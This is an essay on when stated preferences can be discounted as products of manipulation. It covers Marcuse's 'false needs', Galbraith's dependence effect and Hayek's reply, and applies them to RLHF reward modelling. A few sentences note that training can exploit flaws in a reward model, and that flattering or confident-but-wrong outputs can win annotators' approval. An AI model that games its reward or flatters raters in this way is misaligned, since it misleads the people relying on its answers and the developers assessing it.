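# When stated preferences can be discounted as products of manipulation, and what this means for learning human values

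## Preferences, needs and what it means to discount them

Parents, schools, advertisers, employers, poverty, political movements and, more recently, AI systems all shape what people want. Usually nobody minds: if a woman likes cricket because her father took her to matches, people still treat her preference as genuine. But critics have long held that some influences spoil the wants they produce, so that other people should not take those wants at face value. To discount a preference is to give it less weight, or none, as evidence of what the person values or what is good for them. Political philosophers and welfare economists have argued for decades about when that is legitimate. AI developers now face the same question, because they train their systems on what people say they prefer, and those systems can in turn change what people prefer.

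The textbook case is a factory worker in a rich country who says he wants to keep his job, buy a better car and watch television in the evening. A critic replies that he wants these things because the economy, which depends on people working and buying, made him want them. The best-known version of this charge comes from the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, whose *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) calls such wants "false needs", meaning needs that social interests impose on people and that keep them in their place. The worker has some reason to be annoyed, since he answered a question about what he wanted and now hears that the answer is not really his. But the critic has a point about evidence. If a man has only ever had cars and television on offer, he might well ask for them whether or not they were good for him, so his asking does not tell us much.

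### Preference, need, interest and value

A stated preference is what a person says they want or judge better. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what the person chooses or does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the appeal of revealed preferences to rational choice theory, which is supposed to let an observer infer from someone's choices both what they prefer and how strongly. The paper also points out that a preference orders two options without giving the reasons, and that the word can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement that one option is better.

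Needs differ from preferences, since people want many things they do not need, and small children often do not want the food they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes instrumental needs, which depend on some further purpose (an arsonist needs a match), from categorical needs, the things a human being must have to avoid harm.

An interest is what is good for a person. Theories differ on what that is, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) sets out the options. On a preference-satisfaction theory, people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. On an objective-list theory, they are well off to the extent that they have certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, whether or not they want them.

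How a critic can discount a preference depends on the theory of welfare. If your good consists in getting what you want, the critic cannot call a want poor evidence of your good, and has to argue that only some wants count, such as informed ones. On an objective-list theory, any want is fallible evidence of your good. The philosopher Daniel Hausman criticises both the definition of welfare by preferences and the definition of preferences by choices.

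Values are the hardest to define. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), writing at the AI company DeepMind, describes them roughly as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. He adds that, whether or not such facts exist, designers have to work in practice with people's beliefs about them. Below, "value" means such a belief.

One person's stated preferences, revealed preferences, needs, interests and values can all differ. Suppose the worker says in a survey that he would like shorter hours, which is his stated preference. Every month he volunteers for Saturday overtime, which looks like a revealed preference for money over time. He needs sleep. His interest lies in keeping the job but giving up the overtime, because he has enough savings and a weak heart. He most values being a father whose children know him.

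An observer can't tell from the overtime which of these to go by. He may be saving for the car, or he may be afraid that the foreman sacks people who refuse. Gabriel cites the general problem that any observed behaviour would serve many different goals equally well, so an observer who picks one has assumed something about how rational the person is.

What counts as a need also changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's examples include television sets, refrigeration and central heating, which people once regarded as things one might like and now widely regard as needs. The same could happen with the worker's car. If the town closes its bus route, he needs the car to reach his job, and it would be strange to tell him "you only want it because the economy made you". The critic's complaint would then be about the closure, and it could be a good complaint even though the man's need is real.

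### Four responses to a suspect preference

Suppose the worker asks a credit union for a car loan, and the loan officer suspects that an advertising campaign made him want the car. She can give his request full weight, as good evidence that he wants the car and that it would suit him. She can give it less weight and ask about his commute and budget before forming a view. She can replace it with an estimate of what he would want if he had never seen the campaign, perhaps a cheaper car. Or she can act against it and refuse the loan for his own good.

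Counting, down-weighting and replacing are ways of handling evidence, and they result in a belief about the worker. Refusing the loan goes further because it exercises authority over him, and a belief about where his wants came from is not enough by itself to justify that. Philosophers call interfering with someone's choices for their own good paternalism. In what follows, "overriding" means acting against what a person says they want.

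Each can occur without the other. The officer may be convinced that the advertisements made the applicant want the car, and still lend him the money because she thinks the choice is his. Or she may be sure that he would have wanted the car without them, and still turn him down because he cannot repay the loan.

Replacing someone's preference can be mistaken for interpreting it. If she quietly fills in the form for the cheaper car because that is "what he really wants", she has overridden him while describing what she did as interpretation. Gabriel raises a related worry about building AI to follow the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed. Someone has to correct the preferences people actually show, so the method no longer rests on observation alone.

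### What a charge of manufacture has to answer

Whoever says that a want was manufactured, and that others should therefore treat it differently, owes answers to four questions:

1. Did the influence cause the want?
2. Was the influence of a kind that discredits the want?
3. Would the person keep the want on reflection?
4. Who may judge?

Whether advertising caused a preference is a factual question, though critics have often assumed the answer. A correlation between car advertising and car buying does not show that a particular man would have been content with a bicycle if he had never seen the advertising, since he may want a car because he lives eleven miles from the plant where he works.

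Showing that a want has a social cause is not enough to discount it, because every want beyond the most basic has one. Marcuse accepted this, writing that human needs above the biological level "have always been preconditioned". So the critic also has to say what is wrong with the particular influence. It might be manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses, misuses or exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. It might also be deprivation, which can shape preferences without any manipulator. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who, after a life of misfortune and few opportunities, reconcile themselves to their lot more easily than others would. A preference that has shrunk to fit the available options is called an adaptive preference.

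Under what this report calls the endorsement test, a preference counts as someone's own if they would keep it after learning how it arose and thinking it over. The worker might read a full history of the advertising campaign and still want to keep the car because he drives it to see his mother. Even a critic who had shown that the advertising caused his preference, and that its influence was manipulative, would then have to explain why his endorsement should also be discounted.

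Even sympathetic critics worry about who should decide which preferences to discount. Marcuse held that indoctrinated people cannot yet give an answer of their own, but also that "no tribunal can justly arrogate to itself the right" to give it for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a milder version of this problem, using an example from the philosopher James Griffin. A group of scholars must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment, and they prefer the library. Because the equipment serves their health, an outside agency could classify it as a need and the library as a mere desire. Griffin thinks it odd to say that anyone is obliged to give them the equipment instead, since it is their own lives that are at issue.

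### How AI systems learn values from comparisons

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people value from their words, ratings or behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. The most influential method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, then fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. But written examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct answer. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers show paid annotators two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better.

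Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. The question is who the president of South Africa is. One model's answer is Jacob Zuma, and another's is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a caution that political positions change and the user should check. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each output a score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is still the basis of the most common training objective for reward models:

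P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since exp(-1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, which means it predicts that annotators will pick A about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%.

Fitting works in reverse, inferring scores from choices. If annotators picked A in 90 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 2.2. Only the gap has meaning, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as 2 and 1. In the last stage, the developers adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version. Liu and colleagues warn that without this penalty, training may exploit flaws in the reward model and leave the answers no better.

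An annotator's choice is a stated preference, since the annotator is saying which output is better. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from assumptions about how that choice is made. Each annotator has a hidden utility for each response. At the moment of choosing, a random disturbance moves each utility up or down, and the annotator picks the response whose utility is then higher. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Under these assumptions, the answer is a noisy reading of a fixed value, like a bathroom scale's reading of a weight, and the noise averages out over enough readings.

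Collecting more comparisons does not remove the bias that manipulation introduces. Suppose A is better for an annotator by a gap of 1, but B's warm and flattering tone adds 2 to B's appeal while she reads it. The gap is now -1, so she picks A only 27% of the time, and a reward model fitted to her choices will score B above A. A thousand more comparisons under the same influence would make the estimated gap more precise, but it would still be close to -1 instead of 1.

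Adding more raters also doesn't help if the same tone sways them all. Even without manipulation, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that pooling many raters does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the pooled score depends partly on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers.

Practitioners can fairly reply that nobody takes the Bradley-Terry formula for a theory of the mind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explicitly does not claim that human values are literally scalar, and it treats the reward model as a proxy. This answers the complaint that the formula is bad psychology, but it is less help to a developer who needs to know what the proxy is tracking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives two everyday examples of how the proxy can go wrong. An annotator may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or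 may reward confidence in an answer that is wrong.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a more general model that can incorporate distrust of a person's choices. For two options, it multiplies the gap between their scores by a "rationality parameter", β. When β is 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option, so the choice carries no information. As β grows, the person becomes almost certain to pick the better option. A developer could assign a low β to comparisons she distrusts, so that each one moves the fitted scores less. This is the loan officer's second option, giving the answer less weight.

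Replacing the answer is harder, because the developer would have to know which way the influence pushed and how far, and she can't infer that from the choices alone. If she reverses the sign of β and of every score, the formula predicts exactly the same choices, but from a person who reliably picks what they like least. Everyone would reject that reading, but for reasons that come from outside the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule it out.

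Their own objection to the standard model goes further. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. People first judge each option by standards such as honesty or helpfulness, then trade those judgements off where they can, and only then decide. If that is right, an influence could affect any of these steps. Flattery might change what an annotator regards as helpful, or it might leave that unchanged and make her care less about accuracy. A record showing only that she chose B would be the same in both cases.

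### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite any of four influential works on RLHF and AI assistants. They read 94 of them closely, with two annotators per paper. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. Most (82%) used preferences as a stand-in for values, and only 9% based values on principles.

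If a preference is itself the value, rather than evidence of it, it is hard even to ask whether some influence has distorted it. The 82% may overstate how common the habit is in alignment research as a whole, because papers that cite the founding works on learning from human preferences will naturally talk about preferences. The annotators agreed on 75% of their judgements about whether a paper defined values. The finding that 53% of the papers treat values as static bears most directly on manipulation, but the annotators agreed on this only 51% of the time, which is too low to rely on.

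Some developers have also been more careful than the totals suggest. Smart and colleagues quote the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The paper describes the model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

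## Marcuse's argument that workers' need for capitalism is false

Marx expected industrial workers to overthrow capitalism once it had made them miserable enough. By the middle of the twentieth century, workers in rich countries had not done so, and many seemed fairly pleased with their lives. Herbert Marcuse wanted to know why. He belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who drew on Marx and went into exile when the Nazis took power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Marcuse*, several attempts at revolution had already failed in Europe, and the School saw no evidence that workers would rise against their oppressors.

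Marcuse argued that capitalism had given workers needs that tied them to it. He accepted that they lived much better than before, and thought this was why they had stopped asking for a different kind of society.

### The argument step by step

The reasoning comes mostly from the first chapter of *One-Dimensional Man*. Five years later Marcuse (1969), in *An Essay on Liberation*, applied it to organised labour. In outline it runs:

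1. Above the biological level, society shapes which needs people have, how strongly they feel them and what satisfies them.
2. Some of these needs come from groups that profit from repression.
3. By satisfying such needs, people keep the existing order going and become less able to see what is wrong with it or what could replace it.
4. People can nevertheless feel these needs as fully their own and enjoy satisfying them.
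5. So a person's contentment does not show that his needs deserve satisfaction.

"Repression" has a special meaning here. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (1974), in *Marcuse's Theory of Toleration*, traces it to Marcuse's earlier work on Freud. Freud held that civilised life always requires people to hold back some of their desires. Marcuse agreed, but he separated the restraint that survival demands from "surplus repression", which only protects the position of those in charge. A hungry farmer who keeps part of the harvest as seed is doing what survival demands, but if he also goes hungry to pay a landlord who does no work, that extra restraint is surplus.

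The argument depends most on its third premise. The factory worker, for example, buys a better car on credit and works Saturdays to pay for it. By evening he is too tired for anything but television, where he sees an advertisement for next year's model. Nobody has forced him to do this, and he may enjoy the car a great deal. But he has no time or energy left to ask whether a rich society could get by on a shorter working week. Marcuse calls this condition "euphoria in unhappiness" and thinks most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume what advertisements recommend are part of it.

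The conclusion only rules out the worker's contentment as evidence, and leaves open whether his needs are bad.

In 1969 Marcuse went further, writing that in the advanced capitalist countries the majority of organised labour "shares the stabilizing, counterrevolutionary needs of the middle classes". He made exceptions for the unemployed and the "ghetto population" of the United States, and for workers in poorer capitalist countries. He still thought the working class was the only class able to make a revolution, because of its numbers and its place in production, even though it did not want one.

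He even described the need to own and constantly replace consumer goods as "biological". A need is biological in his sense if people cannot function properly when it goes unmet and nothing else can take its place. He explained in a note that he did not mean the word physiologically. Workers had come to need capitalism in this sense. If they did, Marcuse wrote, "we would have to conclude" that liberation would go against the will and prevailing interests of most people.

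Marcuse offered thin evidence for the claim about organised labour. He pointed to what workers bought and to their "emotional revulsion" against nonconformist intellectuals. But a worker can buy a washing machine and still want to own a share of the factory, and can dislike nonconformist intellectuals without being attached to capitalism.

### Two tests for a false need

Marcuse defines a false need by both its origin and its effect. Particular social interests impose it on people in order to repress them, and it perpetuates toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice.

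Judging needs by their origin alone would count too many of them as false. Suppose a mill owner in 1850 opens a school because he wants workers who can read instructions and sit still for ten hours. His pupils come to need books because he wanted to control them, and some go on to read pamphlets and start a union. It would be perverse to call their need for books false. Yet Marcuse sometimes writes as if a need's origin were enough to make it false. However much a person identifies with imposed needs, he says, they "continue to be what they were from the beginning". On that view, it would be pointless to ask the worker whether he would keep his wants after learning how he got them.

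A need's effects alone can't show that it is false either. Hunger has probably kept more people in bad jobs than advertising has, so if a need is false whenever it perpetuates toil, then the need for food is false wherever people must work for wages to eat. Marcuse avoids this conclusion by giving food, clothing and housing an unqualified claim to satisfaction, but the effect criterion doesn't justify that exemption. A want can also have bad effects and still be a person's own. For example, a man may come to want his neighbours humiliated without anyone's influence. Other people would have good reason to stop him, but no reason to tell him that the want isn't really his.

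The two criteria work better when combined, so that a need is false if a group imposed it to keep others down and satisfying it does keep them down. The worker's wish to replace a two-year-old car might qualify, if the manufacturers build cars to wear out and teach buyers to be ashamed of old ones, but his wish for a car that gets him to the plant would not. Marcuse himself says the automobile is not repressive. He objects to an economy in which people can express who they are only by buying things.

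Both halves of the combined test need evidence that is hard to find. The economists John Kenneth Galbraith and Friedrich Hayek had already disagreed about how far producers create the wants they satisfy. On the other half, Wolff, who admired Marcuse's theory, says he does not know how anyone could show that even a single instance of repression was unnecessary. He still thinks the idea is right and that its supporters should try to make it more precise.

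According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the French philosopher Michel Foucault thought that Marcuse exaggerated the role of repression, because power also produces desires and knowledge. If Foucault is right, people may have no needs that power hasn't shaped. Marcuse can partly accept this. He writes that liberation always replaces one system of preconditioning with another, so a true need, for him, is one that people would form under better conditions. But then he has to say which conditions are better before he can identify true needs. His standard is the "optimal development" of all individuals with the resources available, and someone who rejects that moral standard will not accept his list of false needs.

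### What could be false about a need

It is odd to call a want false, because a man who wants a bigger car is not making a claim about the world. The same problem arises for Marx's notion of ideology, by which he meant ideas that serve a ruling class at everyone else's expense. Later Marxists said that people who accept such ideas suffer from false consciousness. In *How Are Ideologies False?*, Leiter (2025) argues that only the beliefs in an ideology can be false, and that the ones that matter are beliefs about people's interests.

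He distinguishes intrinsic interests, which are things good in themselves or essential to survival, from extrinsic interests, which are the means to them. In his view, Marx mostly accused people of mistakes about means. The peasants and urban workers who fought in the French Revolution knew that they were badly off under the monarchy. According to Marx, their mistake was to think that political liberties would free them, when only people with money and education could make much use of those liberties. Marx attacked Thomas Malthus on similar grounds. Malthus argued that relief for the poor would only increase their numbers and so leave them no better off. Malthus only had to persuade the poor that their poverty was unavoidable, not that they were comfortable.

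If the worker's mistake is about means, a critic can investigate it. Perhaps the worker supports the present system because he thinks central heating and medical care require sixty-hour weeks. The critic can then look for countries that provide both with forty-hour weeks. If some do, the critic has a good reason to give the worker's support for the system less weight, and can explain that reason to him.

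But this suits Marx better than Marcuse. Marx's workers already knew they were poor, so he needed only to show them the cause. Marcuse's worker has a house and a car and says that his life is fine, so Marcuse has to argue that the worker is wrong about what is good for him, which is much harder to establish. Leiter does find a claim of this kind in Marx, namely that human beings need creative work that they do for its own sake, and that a lifetime of wage labour can stop them noticing this need. He is sympathetic to the claim but does not defend it, so someone who would rather watch football than make things would still need a reason to accept it.

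Leiter also shows that political opponents can make the same accusation. The American broadcaster Tucker Carlson says that liberal elites pass off their own interests as everybody's, and Marxists say the same of the owners of capital. To decide between them, one has to know what is in most people's interest. A critic therefore can't first establish that people have false consciousness and then use that to work out their real interests.

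### Who may answer while people are not free

Marcuse did not think any tribunal should decide for indoctrinated people which of their needs are true. He thought individuals must decide this themselves "in the last analysis", once they are free to give their own answer. Marcuse had just listed needs he considered false, but by this standard nobody yet has the authority to say which of the worker's needs are false.

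These statements are consistent if we distinguish discounting a person's wants from overriding them. Marcuse can argue that the worker's wants are poor evidence of what is good for him and still hold that nobody is entitled to take the car away. This position is reasonable, and it may be what he intended in 1964, but it gives no way of telling when people have become free. Suppose the worker reads Marcuse, takes a year off, thinks hard and goes back to his overtime. A critic can say that he was not free yet, and could say the same after any number of years.

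It is also unclear how people could become free. By 1969 Marcuse acknowledged that this was a "vicious circle", because people would have to break with their present needs before they could make a revolution, but he could imagine them making that break only in a revolution. He also acknowledged a dilemma about whether domination is still domination when people no longer suffer from it. Answering no would justify any tyranny that keeps its subjects content, while answering yes would mean that individuals are no longer the judges of their own happiness. Marcuse leaned towards yes, since he thought that happiness requires more than a feeling.

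Marcuse (1965) had already proposed a political solution in *Repressive Tolerance*, where he asks who is qualified to tell liberating ideas from repressive ones. He answers, in a phrase borrowed from John Stuart Mill, that everyone "in the maturity of his faculties" is qualified, meaning everyone who has learned to think rationally and independently. He adds that in an indoctrinated society such people would be few, and would not necessarily be the elected representatives. He calls this arrangement a "democratic educational dictatorship of free men".

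Marcuse proposed withdrawing freedom of speech and assembly from movements that promote aggression, armament, chauvinism or racial and religious discrimination, and from those that oppose the extension of public services, social security and medical care. A party campaigning against a state health scheme could therefore lose the right to hold meetings. People would also receive information "slanted in the opposite direction" to counter their indoctrination. Marcuse admitted that this was censorship, but he argued that a hidden censorship already ran through the free media, and that the Nazis might never have come to power if others had silenced them in time.

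Marcuse said that no existing government would carry out his proposal. In a 1968 postscript, he wrote that the alternative to the present system was a struggle for real democracy, not rule by an elite, though he also remarked that political privileges for intellectuals might be no worse than government by politicians, generals and businessmen. He conceded in the same postscript that his proposal presupposes the goal it is meant to achieve.

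This is hard to reconcile with the passage on tribunals, because a minority that recognises its own members as rational and decides which movements may speak is in effect a tribunal. Isaiah Berlin had warned in 1958 that appeals to people's "real" selves could be used to justify coercing their actual ones. Marcuse would reply that the minority is not imposing its tastes, because the difference between progress and regression is a matter of reason and evidence. He thought that a society's resources are largely calculable, and so is the least toil with which it could meet everyone's vital needs. Perhaps economists could calculate how many hours of work a society could spare, but they could not learn from this whether a worker ought to prefer the spare hours to a second car, still less whether he should hear only one side of the question. Wolff, whose essay appeared in the same volume as Marcuse's,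 found much of the analysis "profound and persuasive" but could not accept the conclusion.

### How Marcuse could know

In a hostile 1970 book on Marcuse, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre asked how Marcuse had escaped the indoctrination he found in everyone else, and what gave him the right to tell other people what their true needs were.

One reply is that Marcuse never claimed everybody was equally indoctrinated. He mentions "enclaves such as the intelligentsia" where people can still consider other ideas, and he expected the poor and the unemployed to be less attached to the system because it gave them less. He also grew up in Berlin and reached New York only in July 1934, the month he turned 36. But none of this helps much, because Berlin before the First World War preconditioned people too, and intellectuals have interests of their own, including an interest in a society that takes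 more notice of them.

A better reply to MacIntyre's question is that it doesn't matter how Marcuse escaped. His arguments can be good whatever his upbringing, just as a smoker can be right about tobacco. This reply seems correct, but the worker can use it too. If we should judge Marcuse's views on their merits even though society shaped him, we should judge the worker's reasons for wanting his job and his car the same way. Marcuse can still argue that those reasons are bad, but he can't dismiss them on the basis of where the worker got them.

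A related complaint is that nothing a worker said could count against the theory. If he says he is happy, Marcuse can call this euphoria. If he says he came to his wants unprompted, Marcuse can reply that people's spontaneous reproduction of imposed needs "only testifies to the efficacy of the controls". Protest doesn't count against the theory either, because society can absorb it. Wolff gives the example of "Power to the people", which began as a cry of black militants, became a slogan in the politician John Lindsay's campaign, and was soon afterwards a promise from Richard Nixon.

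In fairness to Marcuse, people often set testimony aside for good reasons. When a drunk driver insists that he is fit to drive, a policeman gives this no weight, however hard the driver insists. But the policeman can check with a breath test, and Marcuse needs a comparable sign of indoctrination, other than the fact that a person disagrees with him.

Marcuse makes one claim that observers could check. He says the underprivileged become radical where the gap in consumption between classes stays wide, and settle down where it narrows. If workers grew more revolutionary as they caught up with the middle class, that would count against him. But workers would also behave as he predicts if they simply had less to complain about. The pattern could therefore confirm that prosperity makes workers less rebellious without showing that it gives them false needs.

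### Why the ruled would adopt their rulers' ideas

The philosopher Jon Elster raised a difficulty for every theory of this type. Several views about how a society should be run circulate in any society, and the theory must explain why the one that suits the rulers wins when others would serve the ruled better. Kogelmann (2025), in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, calls this the origin puzzle. He is concerned with beliefs and Marcuse mainly with needs, but Marcuse faces the same problem. Wolff notes that Marcuse gives no history of how one-dimensional society came about and only a sketchy account of the institutions that maintain it.

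Marxists usually answer that the ruling class owns the newspapers and runs the schools and churches, so the ruled never hear any other view. Kogelmann has two objections, the first of which concerns competition. Imagine two newspapers with rich owners, one of which already prints the rulers' view. If many readers would prefer a rival view, the second paper can make money by printing it, and sooner or later some owner will put profit before class loyalty. The owners' shared silence is as fragile as a price-fixing ring, and it can last only if readers do not much want the rival view.

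His other objection draws on studies suggesting that propaganda mostly strengthens opinions people already hold. In parts of Nazi Germany with no history of anti-Semitism, an increase of one standard deviation in access to radio, the regime's main propaganda tool, was associated with 28% fewer deportations of Jews and 45% fewer letters to the anti-Semitic paper *Der Stürmer*. In Ukraine in 2014, Russian television raised support for pro-Russian candidates in areas that already leaned their way, but lowered it where such candidates had won less than 30% of the vote at the previous election. In the 2000 American presidential election, access to Fox News raised support for George W. Bush by 2.6% among Republicans and lowered it by 0.5% among Democrats.

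These findings are evidence against the view that people believe whatever they hear, but weaker evidence against Marcuse. He anticipated the objection that he overrated the media, and replied that people are already conditioned when they encounter radio and television, and come to them as "preconditioned receptacles of long standing". The studies measure how broadcasts affect adults who already have opinions, so they cannot show how school, work and family life formed those opinions over twenty years. Kogelmann himself says only that the usual answer is incomplete, because something must already incline people towards the rulers' view.

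Kogelmann himself proposes that the view is good for the people who hold it. First, it protects their self-respect. It is painful to think that others are exploiting you, or that your life might have gone much better under fairer rules, and a person who believes that the system is fair or inevitable avoids both thoughts. Second, it motivates them, a point Kogelmann bases on models by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. In a country with a weak welfare state, people who end up poor get little help, so everyone has good reason to work hard, and working hard is easier if you believe that effort pays. People who believe this then vote for low social spending, which keeps the welfare state weak.

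The models are meant to explain why 60% of Europeans but only 29% of Americans believe that the poor are trapped in poverty, although the chances of moving up seem to be similar. Between 1984 and 1999, 34% of Americans in the middle fifth of incomes rose into the top two fifths, compared with 31% of Germans. The figures fit the models, but they don't show that the benefits of a belief cause people to hold it, because Americans and Europeans also differ in their history, churches and political parties.

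People cannot simply decide to believe what suits them, so Kogelmann adds a mechanism by which they look for evidence that supports the belief they want and avoid evidence against it. For example, people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited disorder, rarely take the test for it, and many plan their lives as if they were in no danger. But a woman whom the law forbids to vote or own property can hardly believe that the law treats her as an equal. She might still believe that separate roles for men and women are natural, because that claim is vague enough to survive a good deal of contrary evidence.

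If Kogelmann is right, the factory worker's faith in hard work does him some good, because it gets him out of bed for the Saturday shift. It is neither a trick that others played on him nor a simple error. His faith may also help keep the shift in existence, but the system would not change if he alone stopped believing.

Marcuse's third premise can still be true of workers taken together, since their shared belief may hold up an order that is bad for all of them. But a critic who persuades only a few workers may harm them. Kogelmann ranks the possible outcomes for an oppressed person. The best is to see clearly in a just society, the next best is to have the comforting belief in an unjust one, and the worst is to see clearly in an unjust one. Unless enough people change their minds to bring the system down, the critic has moved his converts from the second outcome to the third. Marcuse would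 surely have answered that it is better to know the truth even when it hurts. Kogelmann admits he does not know whether critics should sometimes keep quiet. He also points out that, in practice, people who benefit from a belief will stop listening when someone starts to criticise it.

### Other reasons for not revolting

Perhaps workers fail to revolt for reasons other than false needs. Revolution is a collective action problem because only those who take part bear the risks, while everybody enjoys the results. Suppose a new order would be worth $10,000 a year to a worker, and his joining the revolt would raise its chance of success by one in a million. His expected gain from joining is one cent a year, and he could lose his job or his life. If the others succeed without him, he gets the $10,000 anyway. So he stays at home, even if he sees his situation clearly and hates it.

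On this account, his inaction is no evidence of what he needs or wants, and Marcuse would be wrong to infer attachment from it. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because voting is easy and safe compared with street fighting. Where workers can vote in secret for a party that promises to abolish capitalism, and most of them vote for something else, fear of the hardship and danger of revolt does not by itself explain their choice. Kogelmann accepts an argument by the philosopher Allen Buchanan that the two explanations are compatible and even support each other. They might do so because a man who knows that his single vote will not decide an election has little reason to examine the beliefs behind it, particularly if they are pleasant.

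The other rival explanation is that workers had done well out of capitalism and knew it. Wolff describes critics who accepted Marcuse's facts but rejected his convictions. To them, his complaint about comfortable workers was the whining of an "armchair revolutionary" who had lost his supporters. Wolff also describes critics on the left who disputed the facts, saying that American workers were not affluent, that the post-war boom was temporary, and that Marcuse had fallen for the propaganda he was attacking. If they were right, his theory explained a contentment that did not exist. More recently, Jacobin's *What Herbert Marcuse Got Right — and Wrong*, a reassessment written for socialists, recommends keeping his account of how rising living standards won workers over and dropping his moralism and his despair about change.

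Marcuse did not deny that workers had gained under capitalism, but he claimed that they could have had something much better and that their satisfaction with the gains kept them from seeing it. He could not tell them what it was. In the essay on tolerance, he wrote that a free society is "unrealistically and undefinably different from the existing ones". A worker who prefers a house he can see to a society that nobody can describe may just be cautious, so his choice need not come from false needs. At the end of *An Essay on Liberation*, Marcuse asks what people would do in a free society and gives a young black girl's answer that, for the first time in their lives, they would be free to think about what they were going to do. The answer is attractive, but it is too vague to help a worker with a mortgage decide whether to give up his job.

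## Galbraith and Hayek on wants created by producers

Six years before *One-Dimensional Man*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a narrower criticism of the same prosperous society than Marcuse, who wanted to show that many of the factory worker's needs were false. Galbraith's main target was the argument, common among economists, that producing more goods must make people in rich countries better off because they still want more. He thought this argument failed if production itself created the wants.

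### The dependence effect

Common sense suggests that a rich man's wants are less urgent than a poor man's, but economists resisted the idea because nobody can rigorously compare the two states of mind. Envy of a neighbour's new car might hurt as much as hunger once did. In *The Dependence Effect* (1958), a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith conceded that he could not prove otherwise, and asked instead where the wants had come from.

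Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, making him crave silk shirts one day and orange squash another. If he did nothing to bring the demons on, there is every reason to find him the shirts. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and everything he does to quiet them stirs them up further, he might wonder whether he needs more shirts or fewer demons. Galbraith thinks economists who praise production for meeting the wants it creates are like someone applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel is turning.

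Galbraith argued that production creates wants in two ways. People see what their neighbours have bought and want it too, and producers advertise. He called this the dependence effect, because wants come to depend on the process that satisfies them. His main evidence that advertising mattered was its cost, about $110 billion in 1987 according to a later edition of his book. He thought such sums were too big for a theory of consumer demand to ignore.

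### Two claims about created wants

Galbraith's formal conclusion is modest. He argues that economists can no longer assume that welfare is greater when production is higher, since "it may be the same". His claim concerns what one can infer from the fact that people got what they wanted.

Suppose the factory worker's satisfaction stands at 50 on some scale. A campaign for the new model makes him ashamed of his two-year-old car, and his satisfaction drops to 40. He buys the new model and returns to 50. He is no more satisfied than he was before the campaign, although the manufacturer has sold one more car. An economist who began measuring after the campaign would see only a man who wanted a car, bought it and gained 10. If the worker also worked extra Saturdays to pay for the car, he is worse off than if nobody had advertised.

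If the campaign makes him worse off by only 2, because looking forward to a new car is mostly pleasant, he ends up 8 ahead after buying it. If it makes him worse off by 15, he ends up 5 behind. The sales figures are identical in all three cases, and they also leave out people who see the advertisement and cannot afford the car. If 100 men lose 10 each and 30 of them gain 10 by buying the car, the total change is -1,000 + 300 = -700, while sales rise by 30 cars.

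Galbraith's argument requires both that production creates wants and that creating them makes people less satisfied. He assumes the second premise in his story of the demons, because an attack by demons is unpleasant. If a want arrives painlessly and satisfying it is a pleasure, then a firm that creates and satisfies the want has done people some good.

The same chapter contains a cruder claim, that created wants matter little. Galbraith writes that if wants are to be urgent, "they must be original with" the person who has them. Nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food, he argues, so a want that advertising can create cannot be very urgent. This is a bad argument, because a man with dangerously high blood pressure may feel well and learn only from a doctor that he urgently needs pills. The argument also fits badly with Galbraith's concession that wants with "bizarre, frivolous or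 even immoral origins" may deserve satisfaction, as long as the process of satisfying them did not create them.

### Hayek's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek accepted that people would not feel most of their wants without the society around them. In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), he wrote that innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing others enjoy things. But he argued that it does not follow that the learned wants are unimportant, hence the "non sequitur" in the title.

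Hayek's best example is literature. Nobody wanted novels before anyone had written them, and Hayek did not think his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope had originated with him. Schools deliberately try to give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to help. If Galbraith's argument showed that wants created by production have little value, it would also show that literature, music and painting have little value.

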